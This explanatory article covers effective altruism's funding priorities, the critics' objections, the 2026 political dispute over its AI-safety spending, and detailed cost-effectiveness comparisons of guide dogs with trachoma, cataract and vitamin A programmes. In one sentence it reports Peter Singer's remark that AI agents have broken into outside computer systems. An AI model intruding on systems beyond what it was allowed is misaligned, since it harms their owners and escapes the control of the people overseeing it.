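# Effective altruism's funding priorities: guide dogs, global health and AI risk

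## What effective altruism funds and what its critics object to

Effective altruism is a social movement, and a loose body of ideas, whose members try to work out which uses of money and time help others most and then give their own accordingly. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, defines it as both a research field and a practical community. *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, an essay defending the movement, repeats this definition. Members differ from most donors in that they try to give a stranger abroad the same weight as a neighbour, and they compare charities by cost-effectiveness, the benefit a charity produces per dollar it spends.

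In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026) credits a thought experiment he published in 1972 with helping to inspire the Oxford students who started the movement. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to jump in, even if it ruins a pair of shoes. Singer argues that people in rich countries are in this position all the time, because cheap measures such as bednets against malaria would save children whom nobody is saving.

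*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the start of effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they consider most effective. Ord and MacAskill had begun by researching the cost-effectiveness of charities that fight global poverty, according to the review essay *Lessons of Effective Altruism*. In the United States, two former hedge fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had founded GiveWell in 2007 out of a similar interest in which charities were most cost-effective.

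GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates what health programmes achieve per dollar, then recommends and funds those that do best. Nearly all of this work is in global health, meaning health and anti-poverty work in low- and middle-income countries. According to Olvera (2026), *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, GiveWell's top charities provide bednets, drugs to prevent malaria during the season when it spreads, vitamin A supplements, and cash for parents who have their infants vaccinated. Giving What We Can still manages the 10% pledge and runs a donation platform.

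The largest funder associated with the movement is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and began largely with the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It makes grants in several "causes", the movement's word for broad problems that money can address, such as global health or farm animal welfare. Some of its choices surprise people who know the movement only from the news. Olvera points out, for instance, that it was the first big funder of the American campaign to build more housing.

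Effective altruism also funds work on AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Malaria and farm animals were the movement's better-known causes in its early years. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, dates the rise of AI work to more recent years and links it to "longtermists", people who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. However, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI as early as 2017. Not every member accepted the idea at once. An AFP report published by eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at a movement conference in New York in October 2026, who remembered finding it "a little bit off-putting" before he came to accept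 it.

### Guide dog charities and who pays for them

People introducing effective altruism used guide dogs as a teaching example. They argued that the money needed to provide one trained dog for a blind person in a rich country could save many more people from blindness in a poor one.

The British charity Guide Dogs, which dates from 1934, breeds most of its own dogs as well as training them. They are chiefly Labradors, golden retrievers and German shepherds. Volunteers raise the puppies at home and get them used to shops, buses and restaurants. Formal training starts when a dog is 12 to 14 months old and takes about 26 weeks, including three to five weeks working directly with its future owner. Dogs retire by their eleventh birthday, so a partnership lasts at most about nine years, after which the owner needs another dog.

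Guide Dogs created 518 new partnerships in 2024, and its breeding programme produced 1,379 puppies, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2024). Some puppies never qualify as guide dogs, and a few of these become "buddy dogs" for children with sight loss. The Seeing Eye, a North American school, had 1,437 working teams in September 2025, mainly in the United States and Canada, according to *The Annual Report 2025*.

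Schools usually provide the dog free or for a token sum. The British figures fit with this. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of Guide Dogs records an income of £156.4 million in 2024, of which only £1.6 million came from charitable activities, the category that would include any fees from users. Government grants and contracts added less than £1.8 million. Donations and legacies brought in £143.4 million. Legacies (gifts left in wills) made up £76.2 million of this, close to half of all income. Sponsor a Puppy, through which supporters give regularly towards a particular young dog, raised £47.0 million.

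Fundraising cost £45.9 million out of total spending of £158.9 million, and the other £113.0 million went on charitable activities. That £113.0 million also supports existing partnerships and pays for services to blind children and their families, so dividing it by 518 would not give the cost of a dog.

### Three complaints that often arrive together

A critic who brings up guide dogs and a critic who brings up AI can sound as if they're making one argument. They are making at least two, and it helps to pull the criticism apart into three claims:

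1. Neglect: effective altruists give little or nothing to charities such as guide dog schools.
2. Bad reasoning: their reason for giving little or nothing is a bad one.
3. Displacement: money that could buy proven help goes to speculative work on AI.

Neglect is the easiest objection to assess because it is broadly accurate as a description. A movement that ranks charities by benefit per dollar and funds the top of the ranking will leave most charities out, and no guide dog school is among GiveWell's top charities. Some critics go further and say that the movement takes money away from the charities it ranks low. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that ratings groups act as "king-makers" in animal advocacy, raising up the organisations they deem effective, partly defunding others, and pressing still others to change their mission to score well.

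Crary's example is animal charities, which get a large share of their money from the movement. Guide dog schools seem to depend on it less. The income of Guide Dogs rose from £125.9 million in 2020 to £156.4 million in 2024, roughly in line with British inflation. This doesn't establish what the charity would have raised without effective altruism, but there is no obvious sign of lost income. Guide Dogs relies on gifts in wills and puppy sponsorships, so a bad rating from GiveWell would do it little harm.

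Most of the academic criticism of effective altruism concerns bad reasoning. Iason Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* sets out the objections of activists and aid providers, who say that the movement is insensitive to justice because it overlooks equality, urgency and rights, and that a bias in its methods leads it to wrong conclusions about what to do. Crary (2024) later criticises its use of the words "evidence" and "reason". On this account, effective altruists rely on randomised controlled trials (studies that randomly assign people to receive a programme or not) and the metrics of welfare economics. Crary calls this a highly technical approach that goes well beyond what people ordinarily mean by evidence, and adds that aid experts knew before the movement existed that a good trial doesn't guarantee a programme will work in real life.

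*Lessons of Effective Altruism* is milder. It argues that the movement offers a better way to donate than "warm-glow giving", which mainly makes the giver feel good. It traces the movement's problems to the drive to do the most good and to counting only improvements in individual welfare.

*Misanthropic Altruism* (Pirate Wires, 2026), an essay first published in the magazine *Compact*, makes a conservative case against effective altruism, starting from a parent's love for a daughter. It argues that human obligations belong to particular people in particular places, and that effective altruists treat preferring those near to you as an evolutionary defect. This conflicts with the objections that Gabriel collects. Activists who appeal to equality and rights generally think donors owe distant poor people more, or owe it on different terms, while the *Compact* essay would let donors care less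 about them than about their own. Someone could use either argument to defend guide dogs, but it would be hard to use both at once.

The displacement complaint is about what the movement does with its money now. Jacob Davis makes it in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). By Davis's count, well over half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety. Coefficient Giving looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and Davis argues that AI safety is neither neglected nor tractable. It is not neglected, on this argument, because Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as focused on safety, went to the stock market at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. It is not tractable because researchers have no robust technical road map to safe AI.

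The point about Anthropic is weaker than it looks, because a company's market value mostly reflects what investors expect to earn from building and selling AI. It is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on making AI safe. Davis partly answers this by arguing that safety research and the improvement of AI systems tend to advance together, and many people inside the movement share this worry.

The three disputes should be kept apart because they don't depend on one another. If no effective altruist had ever considered AI, guide dogs would still lose the comparison with preventing blindness. Crary's doubts about trials would be just as strong, since Ord and MacAskill started out by ranking charities that fight poverty. If that comparison were wrong and guide dog schools deserved the money, Davis's question about why so many grants go to AI safety and so few to global health would still need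 an answer.

Davis, a critic of effective altruism, accepts that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, is a better place for money than many of its competitors. Davis says that many critics are wrong to attack the movement's founding principles, because the trouble lies in what happened to those principles. On that view, the money spent on AI should have followed the movement's older reasoning, which would have directed it to bednets and none of it to guide dog schools.

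### The dispute of autumn 2026

Until recently, effective altruism was debated by philosophers, donors and magazine writers. It became a partisan issue in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower AI development and President Trump dismissed the fears behind the call as a hoax. The US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with ties to the movement. Nolan and Forlini observe that the movement is an easy target for the administration because about 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey on the movement's own forum.

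Later that month, a memo circulated in the White House accusing the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author is a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House, although people call it "the White House memo". The memo mentions shrimp because some effective altruists take seriously the possibility that shrimp can suffer. Its main target was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom it places at the foundation of the movement, though he says he isn't a member.

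"Shrimp over families" is a short form of the bad-reasoning claim. The complaint is that effective altruists care about the wrong beings, regardless of whether bednets work or what a guide dog costs. The memo comes closer to the argument over AI in its phrase about hypothetical people and in the next phrase, where it accuses the movement of putting "possible machine minds over Americans".

The movement's critics on the left were also harsh. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Davis's article followed in November and charged that the money increasingly circulates among effective altruists themselves. Both could also point to Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's best-known donor, whom a jury convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed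 in 2022.

Singer replied in October, mostly by pointing to the health work. By GiveWell's figures, donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives, an estimate that depends on the accuracy of its models, while the administration attacking them had cut foreign aid to the world's poorest. Singer also defended the work on AI, arguing that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI systems might not follow human wishes, and that AI agents had since broken into outside computer systems. But Singer rejected the label "AI doomer" and thinks AI can go well. The estimated lives saved are a strong answer to the charge of "shrimp over families", but they don't settle Davis's question of whether additional money should go to bednets or to AI safety.

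Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, tried to prevent this confusion when he took the job. "EA is not AI safety", he wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, adding that it is not longtermism or effective giving either. He wanted the movement to stand for the question of how best to help, rather than a fixed answer. In November 2026 he conceded to AFP that AI safety "gets the most emphasis right now", and said that some of the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand them in good faith. But he said that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. This need not contradict Davis, who counted one funder's grants in a single year, while Robinson was talking about many years and, it seems, all funders.

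## Cost-effectiveness and how much charities differ

Ranking charities by benefit per dollar is worth the trouble only if they differ a lot. If the best charity did 10% more good than an ordinary one, donors could follow their own interests and hardly anyone would be worse off. The best-known case that the differences are far larger is Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), an essay for the Center for Global Development, a policy research organisation. Ord, one of the founders of Giving What We Can, wrote it mainly for the people who decide how to spend health budgets. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

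1. People's health matters equally, whoever and wherever they are.
2. A budget is a fixed sum, so a dollar spent on one treatment is a dollar that another treatment doesn't get.
3. Treatments differ enormously in how much health they produce per dollar.
4. So anyone who spends a budget without regard to cost-effectiveness gives up most of the good it could have done.

Someone who thinks compatriots count for more than strangers can reject the first premise. The second premise is close to simple accounting, but Ord also uses it to answer people who dislike putting health and money on the same scale. With a fixed budget, people can compare benefits, such as saving one thousand people or ten thousand with the same money, without deciding what a life is worth in dollars.

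Ord opens with the guide dog comparison and then calls it unrealistic, partly because officials can rarely move a health budget from a rich country to a poor one. Private donors can give to poor countries instead, so the comparison applies better to them than to the officials Ord mainly addresses.

### Measuring health in DALYs

To compare treatments for malaria and deafness, health economists need a common unit. In global health they mostly use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one lost year of healthy life. They add the years a person loses by dying early to the years lived with a condition, weighting each year lived with the condition by its severity, from 0 for full health to 1 for something as bad as death.

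Ord's example is a condition that leaves someone deaf for the last ten years of life and then kills them five years early. If deafness has a weight of 33.3%, the loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. A programme that prevented 100 such cases for $100,000 would avert 833 DALYs, or 8.33 per $1,000.

British officials use a similar measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts healthy years gained. In later evidence to a parliamentary committee, Ord valued curing blindness in someone with 20 years left to live at 10 QALYs, because economists count a year of blindness as about half a year of full health.

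People disagree about whether the disability weights in DALYs are fair to disabled people. Ord argues that the details rarely change how treatments rank, because reasonable choices of weights and other settings can shift a DALY figure by up to a factor of two, while treatments often differ by a factor of a hundred.

Ord also distinguishes this method, cost-effectiveness analysis, from cost-benefit analysis, in which economists estimate what each person would pay for a benefit, add up the sums and divide by the cost. If a rich patient would pay $500 to be cured of an infection and a poor one could pay only $10, the rich patient's cure counts fifty times as much. Cost-effectiveness analysis measures the benefit in DALYs or lives, so the two cures count the same. Economists can avoid the problem in cost-benefit analysis by weighting each dollar by how much it matters to the person paying. A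 commenter on the forum copy of Ord's essay pointed out that British and French official guidelines already mention this practice, though it is still fairly rare.

### From 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000

Ord took the evidence for the third premise from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 reference work by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two American partners.

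Ord first compares five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, does the least good per dollar. Antiretroviral drugs do about 50 times as much, and preventing mothers from passing on the virus does five times as much as the drugs. Handing out condoms does about twice as much good as that, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers does about twice as much again. Education does 1,400 times as much good per dollar as the surgery, even though a rich country would consider the surgery worth its cost.

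Across the 108 interventions, estimates range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. The least effective intervention therefore costs $50,000 per year of healthy life, the median one $200 and the best a little over $3. The best is 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, which is Ord's headline figure, and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. If a funder split its money equally among the 108, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

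A funder who picks the median intervention instead of the best loses about 98% of the possible benefit. Ord thinks other moral concerns seldom matter that much. For example, it may be unfair to treat a million people in a fairly affluent city when the same money could have treated a million people across the city and poorer rural areas, but Ord doesn't think the unfairness cancels 99% of the value.

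Ord accepted that the estimates could be wrong, and replied that a 150-fold gap between the best and worst interventions would remain even if the best were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better. But hardly anyone sets out to fund the worst programme on a list, so the gap between the median and the best matters more. If the best were ten times worse than estimated, that gap would shrink from 60-fold to sixfold.

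### The deworming errors

GiveWell had already found a DCP2 estimate that was wrong by nearly a hundredfold. DCP2 put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, which made it the second most cost-effective intervention in DCP2. After months of correspondence with six scholars, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure. Its September 2011 blog post, *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, lists five mistakes. Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY.

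Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from reducing cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The figures implied that 22% of Latin American schoolchildren had this impairment, when the true share was about 0.23%, and that it was nearly as bad as being blind. Whoever built the spreadsheet had counted children at risk as children affected, which inflated the number twentyfold, and had applied a rate for a million children to about 200,000, which inflated it another fivefold. The severity weight was 0.463 instead of 0.024 because someone had swapped it with the weight for a different symptom. The two remaining mistakes concerned another worm, and one of them had made deworming look slightly worse.

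In Ord's units, deworming drops from about 293 DALYs per $1,000, near the top, to about 3, which is below the median. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic because it ignored long-term effects, and put its own best estimate at $30 to $80 per DALY, still two to seven times better than the median. The year before, GiveWell had learned of a misplaced decimal point in DCP2's figure for schistosomiasis, another worm disease. The published range was $3.36 to $6.92 and should have been $336 to $692.

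It is hard to judge how far this discredits the other estimates. GiveWell examined the deworming estimate closely partly because the figure looked too good, so it isn't representative of the whole list. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who commented on the post, gave another highly rated DCP2 estimate a 90% chance of having no simple calculation errors as large as a factor of 100, and a 70% chance of having none as large as a factor of ten.

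Two months later, GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* argued that such estimates are too simple and too sensitive to small changes in their inputs. During the correction work, the estimated cost of deworming had moved between $3.41 and $529 per DALY as staff changed one assumption after another. The post also pointed out that in most fields a badly wrong number eventually produces strange results that somebody notices, while in aid people can go on using it indefinitely; no one had caught the deworming error in five years.

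### The same pattern in other fields

One bad estimate doesn't tell us whether the overall spread is real. Benjamin Todd set out to check this in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). 80,000 Hours is a careers advice organisation within the movement, and Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Todd gathered every dataset he could find and compared the average of the top 2.5% of interventions with the median and with the mean:

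| Interventions compared | Top 2.5% against the median | Top 2.5% against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poorer countries (DCP2) | 52 times | 11 times |
| Health in poorer countries (DCP2's successor, DCP3) | 38 times | 10 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social programmes (beneficial ones only) | 68 times | 16 times |
| Schooling in low- and middle-income countries | 220 times | 20 times |
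| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times |
| Schooling in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

British schooling is the exception, possibly because most of its figures combine several studies and so are less noisy. Nearly a fifth of the US social programmes did more harm than good, and Todd left these out of the comparison above.

The mean is a fairer measure than the median for most purposes, because it accounts for the chance that a donor picking at random will choose one of the best programmes. In DCP2 the mean is 23 DALYs per $1,000, more than four times the median, because a few excellent interventions raise it.

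### Why the best estimates are usually too high

Each estimate in these datasets is the true value plus some error, and the programmes at the top of a list got there partly because their errors happened to be favourable. They tend to look worse when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Todd's extreme case is a lottery in which 1,000 people buy tickets and one wins. Afterwards, the winning ticket is worth far more than the rest, but nobody could have gained anything by trying to choose it in advance.

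Bednets are an example of how large the correction can be. DCP2 estimated that they averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. In 2022 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a life for a little under $5,000 in some countries. If a life saved counts as 30 DALYs, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, or about a fifteenth of DCP2's figure. Todd attributes some of the fall to charities having used up the best opportunities, and most of it to the original estimate being too high. Bednets were still among the best options GiveWell could find. But 6 is barely above DCP2's old median of 5, and nobody knows how far that median would fall if someone checked the other interventions as carefully.

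*Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits a power law to DCP3's cost-effectiveness estimates for 93 health interventions. Under a power law, the share of interventions above any given level of cost-effectiveness, x, is proportional to x^−α, so a smaller α means the best interventions are further ahead of the rest. The fit gives α = 1.11, which would make an intervention at the edge of the top 1% about 8 times as cost-effective as one at the edge of the top 10%. Simulations in the post suggest that if the estimates are typically off by 100%, the true α is nearer 1.8 and the ratio is about 3.6. The title overstates the evidence, since a lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail, fits the data equally well.

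Charities may also differ by more than the trial data suggest. Researchers seldom run expensive trials of programmes that look hopeless, so the datasets leave out many of the least effective ones. A bednet's value also varies by place, because the malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about five times Kenya's and 50 times India's. Trials also tend to miss research, advocacy and policy change, which produced some of philanthropy's greatest successes. After weighing all this, Todd guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are actually 3 to 10 times better than the mean, and probably nearer 3. Including programmes that nobody can measure in advance might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10, though Todd says this second range is based on an impression.

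### Effects that the estimates leave out

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, is more sceptical of big multipliers. In a 2014 essay, he suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within a single field. His main reason is that every charity has side effects, such as training staff, spreading ideas and inspiring donors, and a charity that is far ahead on its main job is unlikely to be equally far ahead on its side effects.

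In an example from Tomasik, charity A scores 1,000 on its main effect and charity B scores 1. On three side effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A's score is about 147 times B's when side effects are included, down from 1,000 times on the main effect alone.

This calculation assumes that side effects add to the main effect. Philosophy for Programmers' *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a blog reply, assumes instead that they multiply it. If total impact is direct impact D times a follow-on factor F, then expected impact is E[D] × E[F], and a thousandfold gap in expected direct impact between two charities produces a thousandfold gap in expected total impact. This holds only if F is unrelated to D and is the same on average for both charities.

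Real charities probably show both patterns. Children who don't catch malaria may earn more as adults, but that gain is roughly proportional to the number of children protected, so counting it barely changes the ratio between two health charities' cost-effectiveness. Staff training and publicity are closer to the pattern Tomasik describes, since a weak charity can provide them nearly as well as a strong one.

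Tomasik also considers what would have happened without the donation. If a charity is obviously excellent, other donors will probably fund it, so one person's gift changes less than the charity's average results suggest. Childhood vaccination, for example, is among the most cost-effective interventions in DCP2, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies already pay for nearly all of it. A donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar given, but DCP2's figures are averages. Giving What We Can's *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* gives this as one reason why the organisation, which is Ord's own, stopped relying on DCP2 to compare charities. Another reason is that DCP2 assessed interventions, and a charity that delivers one may have costs that DCP2 didn't include.

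### What donors and experts believe

Experts see much larger differences in cost-effectiveness between charities than the public does. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to compare the most cost-effective charity helping the world's poorest people with an average one. The median answer was that the best was 1.5 to 2 times as cost-effective, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer from 45 experts in fields such as health economics and charity evaluation was 100 times. Members of the effective altruism movement said 50 times.

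The researchers then tested whether beliefs about how much charities differ affect giving. They asked 423 people how they would split an imaginary $100 between a top charity and an average one. Among those who had read that the best charities are 1.5 times as effective, 38% gave everything to the top charity. Among those who had read that they are 100 times as effective, 56% did.

Donors and experts clearly disagree, but the experts' figure of 100 is an opinion, not a measurement of the gap. Todd points out that the question didn't say whether "average" meant the median or the mean, and that the experts may have been thinking of past results without allowing for overestimation. He finds a hundredfold gap plausible if the comparison is with the median, and he thinks it would be reasonable to trust the experts over his own estimate.

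The Happier Lives Institute (2025), which rates charities by how much happiness they produce, asked 1,999 Americans a similar question about charities of every kind, and the median answer was 3 times. In the same article, the institute first says that the best charities are about 1,000 times better than a typical one in a rich country, but later gives a figure of about 131 times for its top five against typical British charities. The figures come from a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Plant, McGuire and colleagues' *Giving to others* (2025), which also reports that nobody has published evaluations of large, well-known charities. Many of those charities run hundreds of programmes at once, so any comparison of the best charity with the average one relies partly on a guess about the average.

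### What survives a smaller gap

Ord's conclusion depends much less on the exact ratio between charities than the debate over it suggests. If the best option is r times as good as the one a funder picks, the funder gives up 1 − 1/r of the possible benefit. That loss is 99.99% when r is 15,000, 99% when it is 100, 90% when it is 10, and still two-thirds when it is 3, the bottom of Todd's range.

Moving $1 million to a programme ten times as cost-effective achieves as much as giving that programme $900,000 of new money. If the programme were only 30% more cost-effective, the equivalent would be about $230,000. Ord's claim that redirecting funds is almost as good as finding new ones therefore requires a gap of about ten times, not thousands of times.

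The ranking is less certain when the gap between charities is smaller. A twofold disagreement over DALYs matters little when one charity is 60 times as cost-effective as another, but it could be decisive when the difference is only threefold, especially if combined with some extra concern for the worst off. The order of the top few charities is therefore much less certain than the case for choosing one of them over a typical programme.

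Giving What We Can still tells donors that many of them can easily do 100 times as much good, and says this is compatible with Todd's estimate of 3 to 10 times. Todd compares the best programmes with one picked at random from the same field. Giving What We Can thinks most donors start nearer the median, and it also counts the gain from switching fields.

In Todd's data, the average British public health measure produces 1 QALY per £1,000, and even the top 2.5% produce only 15.4, while the average DCP2 intervention averts 23 DALYs per $1,000. Regression to the mean affects this comparison less because it uses whole lists, not just the entry with the highest estimate on each. Most of a British donor's potential gain therefore seems to come from funding health care in a poorer country, rather than from choosing a particular charity there.

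## Guide dogs compared with preventing blindness

The guide dog example compares two ways of spending money on blindness, whereas comparisons between a charity at home and one abroad usually involve different problems, such as schooling and malaria. In Ord's example, someone with $40,000 could provide one blind American with a guide dog or cure more than 2,000 people of blindness. If all those people matter equally, buying the dog wastes about 99.95% of the good the money could have done.

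Ord took the cost of a guide dog from American schools. Guide Dogs of America put the cost of training the dog at $19,000, and teaching the owner to work with it brings the total to $38,000. Guiding Eyes for the Blind estimated $40,000 for each partnership, and The Seeing Eye $50,000. For preventing blindness, Ord used DCP2, in which Joseph Cook and colleagues put surgery for trachoma, an infectious eye disease, at $7.14 with a 77% cure rate.

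Giving What We Can, which first published Ord's essay, had a shorter version of the example on its website by 2011. Jeff Kaufman quotes it in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023) and thinks effective altruists first picked up the example from the website. In this version, a guide dog costs $50,000, and the same money prevents 2,600 years of blindness. That is about $19 per year of blindness, while Ord's figures work out at about $19 per person, so the two versions conflict unless the typical patient would have been blind for only one year.

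Singer, who credits Ord with the comparison, brought it to a far larger audience in a 2013 TED talk. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that it costs about $40,000 to train a guide dog and its owner, and between $20 and $50 to "cure" a blind person in a developing country who has trachoma. Surgeons can't cure blindness from trachoma for $50, and they usually can't cure it at all.

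### How trachoma leads to blindness

Trachoma is a bacterial infection that spreads between children and from children to their mothers, mostly where water is scarce, flies are common and people live close together. An old research page by Giving What We Can explains how it blinds people. Chronic infection eventually turns the eyelid inwards, a stage called trichiasis, in which the lashes rub against the eyeball and every blink hurts. Some people pull out the lashes with tweezers. The rubbing scars the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, and the person typically goes blind between the ages of 30 and 40.

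A surgeon can correct the eyelid so that the lashes no longer touch the eye. This relieves the pain and should stop further scarring, but it doesn't remove existing scars. In *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009), GiveWell drew on a review by Matthew Burton, who found that patients may gain about one line on an eye chart. The main benefit is that the surgery prevents some patients from going blind.

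To work out what that benefit costs, a donor has to know how many patients would have gone blind without the operation and how often the trichiasis comes back. Nobody has a good figure for either. Burton put recurrence as high as 40% to 60%, while GiveWell (2009), in a separate report on trachoma, cites studies in which 20% to 40% of eyelids had relapsed within a year. GiveWell also found no trial showing that surgery prevents blindness. Trials had shown only that it gets rid of the trichiasis, and doctors infer from the way the disease develops that this prevents blindness. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't give a donor an estimate of how many cases of blindness the surgery prevents.

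Cataract surgery can cure blindness. A cataract is a clouding of the lens, usually in old age, and a surgeon can replace the lens with an artificial one, after which the cataract can't return. Cataracts caused about half of the world's blindness in 2010, some 20 million cases. Singer later said that he used to discuss cataract surgery in his lectures, which may be how he came to say "cure" in the TED talk.

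### Redoing the arithmetic

Ord's price of $7.14 is for one eye, so the cost per person is two operations divided by the success rate:

(2 × $7.14) ÷ 0.77 ≈ $18.50

At that price $40,000 pays for about 2,160 people. The calculation is sound only if every patient would otherwise have gone blind.

GiveWell tried to estimate how many people with trichiasis go blind. About 10 million people had trichiasis, and published estimates of the number blind from trachoma ranged from about 1 million to 3 million. If both numbers were stable over time, 10% to 30% of people with trichiasis go blind. If half of all operations fail because the trichiasis returns, surgeons must do 6 to 20 operations to prevent one case of blindness. GiveWell assumed that each operation costs $20 to $60, so preventing one case costs $120 to $1,200, and the price of a guide dog would prevent 33 to 333 cases.

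This method is rough because dividing the number of blind people by the number with trichiasis gives the share who go blind only if people spend about as long blind as they do with trichiasis. Nobody had checked whether they do. GiveWell warned that the range could be much too high or much too low. If the $20 to $60 covers only one operation, patients who need surgery on both eyes would also push the cost up.

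GiveWell (2016) started from a price of $50 to $100 per cataract operation. Many patients can still see fairly well before surgery, and estimates of the share who are blind or severely impaired ranged from 10% to 47%. (Someone with severe impairment can't make out at 6 metres what a person with normal sight sees at 60.) GiveWell guessed that surgery works for 80% to 95% of these blind or severely impaired patients. The cost for each person whose sight returns is therefore $50 ÷ (0.47 × 0.95), or $112, in the best case and $100 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80), or $1,250, in the worst.

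In May 2017, GiveWell's *Update on our views on cataract surgery* put the cost of restoring one person's sight at roughly $1,000. GiveWell chose a number near the top of its range because a charity that can show it causes operations that would not otherwise happen will probably have to pay to find the patients, and because GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates tend to get worse the longer its staff work on them. At that figure, a guide dog costs as much as restoring the sight of 40 people.

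The $1,000 could be too high, since GiveWell counted nothing for patients whose operation saves them from going blind later. It could also be too low, since a national survey in Pakistan found that almost a third of cataract operations had left the patient with severely impaired sight, while GiveWell used a failure rate of 5% to 20%. More recent prices don't change the comparison much. In *The Economic Benefits of Cataract Surgery* (2026), the Mo Dewji Foundation, a Tanzanian charity that has performed 13,900 cataract operations, reports that its cost per operation has fallen from $123 to about $67. With GiveWell's other inputs, that would mean $150 to $840 per person, or 48 to 267 people for the price of a guide dog.

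Kaufman estimated the cost of preventing blindness with vitamin A supplements. Severe vitamin A deficiency can blind children, and GiveWell recommends Helen Keller Intl, a charity that supplies the supplements. On GiveWell's rough numbers, 1.3% of the children would have night blindness without supplements, 10% of those would go fully blind, and the supplements prevent about two-thirds of cases. That comes to one case of blindness prevented for every 1,100 children. Two doses cost about $2.70, so preventing a case costs about $3,000.

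| Estimate | Cost per case | Cases for the price of a $40,000 dog | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, trachoma | $18.50 | about 2,160 | Every patient would otherwise go blind, and 77% of operations succeed |
| Singer's TED talk, trachoma | $20 to $50 | 800 to 2,000 | Same reasoning as Ord, with a more cautious price |
| GiveWell, trachoma | $120 to $1,200 | 33 to 333 | 10% to 30% of patients would go blind, and half relapse after surgery |
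| GiveWell, cataract | about $1,000 | 40 | The price includes finding patients; only people already blind or severely impaired count |
| Kaufman, vitamin A | about $3,000 | 13 | One child in 1,100 is saved from blindness; the lives saved count for nothing |

The vitamin A row is the least favourable to prevention, but GiveWell recommends the programme for the deaths it averts, so the row is a poor guide to the cheapest way of preventing blindness. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, Helen Keller Intl saves a life for about $3,500. On these estimates, $40,000 would save about 11 children's lives as well as preventing the 13 cases of blindness.

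The dog prices in the comparison are also old. American consumer prices have risen by roughly half since about 2010, so a $40,000 partnership would cost around $60,000 today if the schools' costs rose at the same pace. Using the newer price would make guide dogs compare less favorably unless surgery costs rose by the same proportion, and the Tanzanian figure suggests that some surgery has become cheaper.

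### The 2017 fact check

*Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* appeared in May 2017, after the example had been in use for at least six years. The fact-checker pointed out that GiveWell, the organisation speakers usually went on to recommend, had published a much less favourable estimate in 2009. Giving What We Can was still telling readers on its website that a $100 operation could prevent 1 to 30 years of blindness and another 1 to 30 years of low vision, "according to GiveWell.org". GiveWell had published those figures, but it had also told readers to treat them with "extreme caution" and said that it no longer trusted DCP2, on which they were based.

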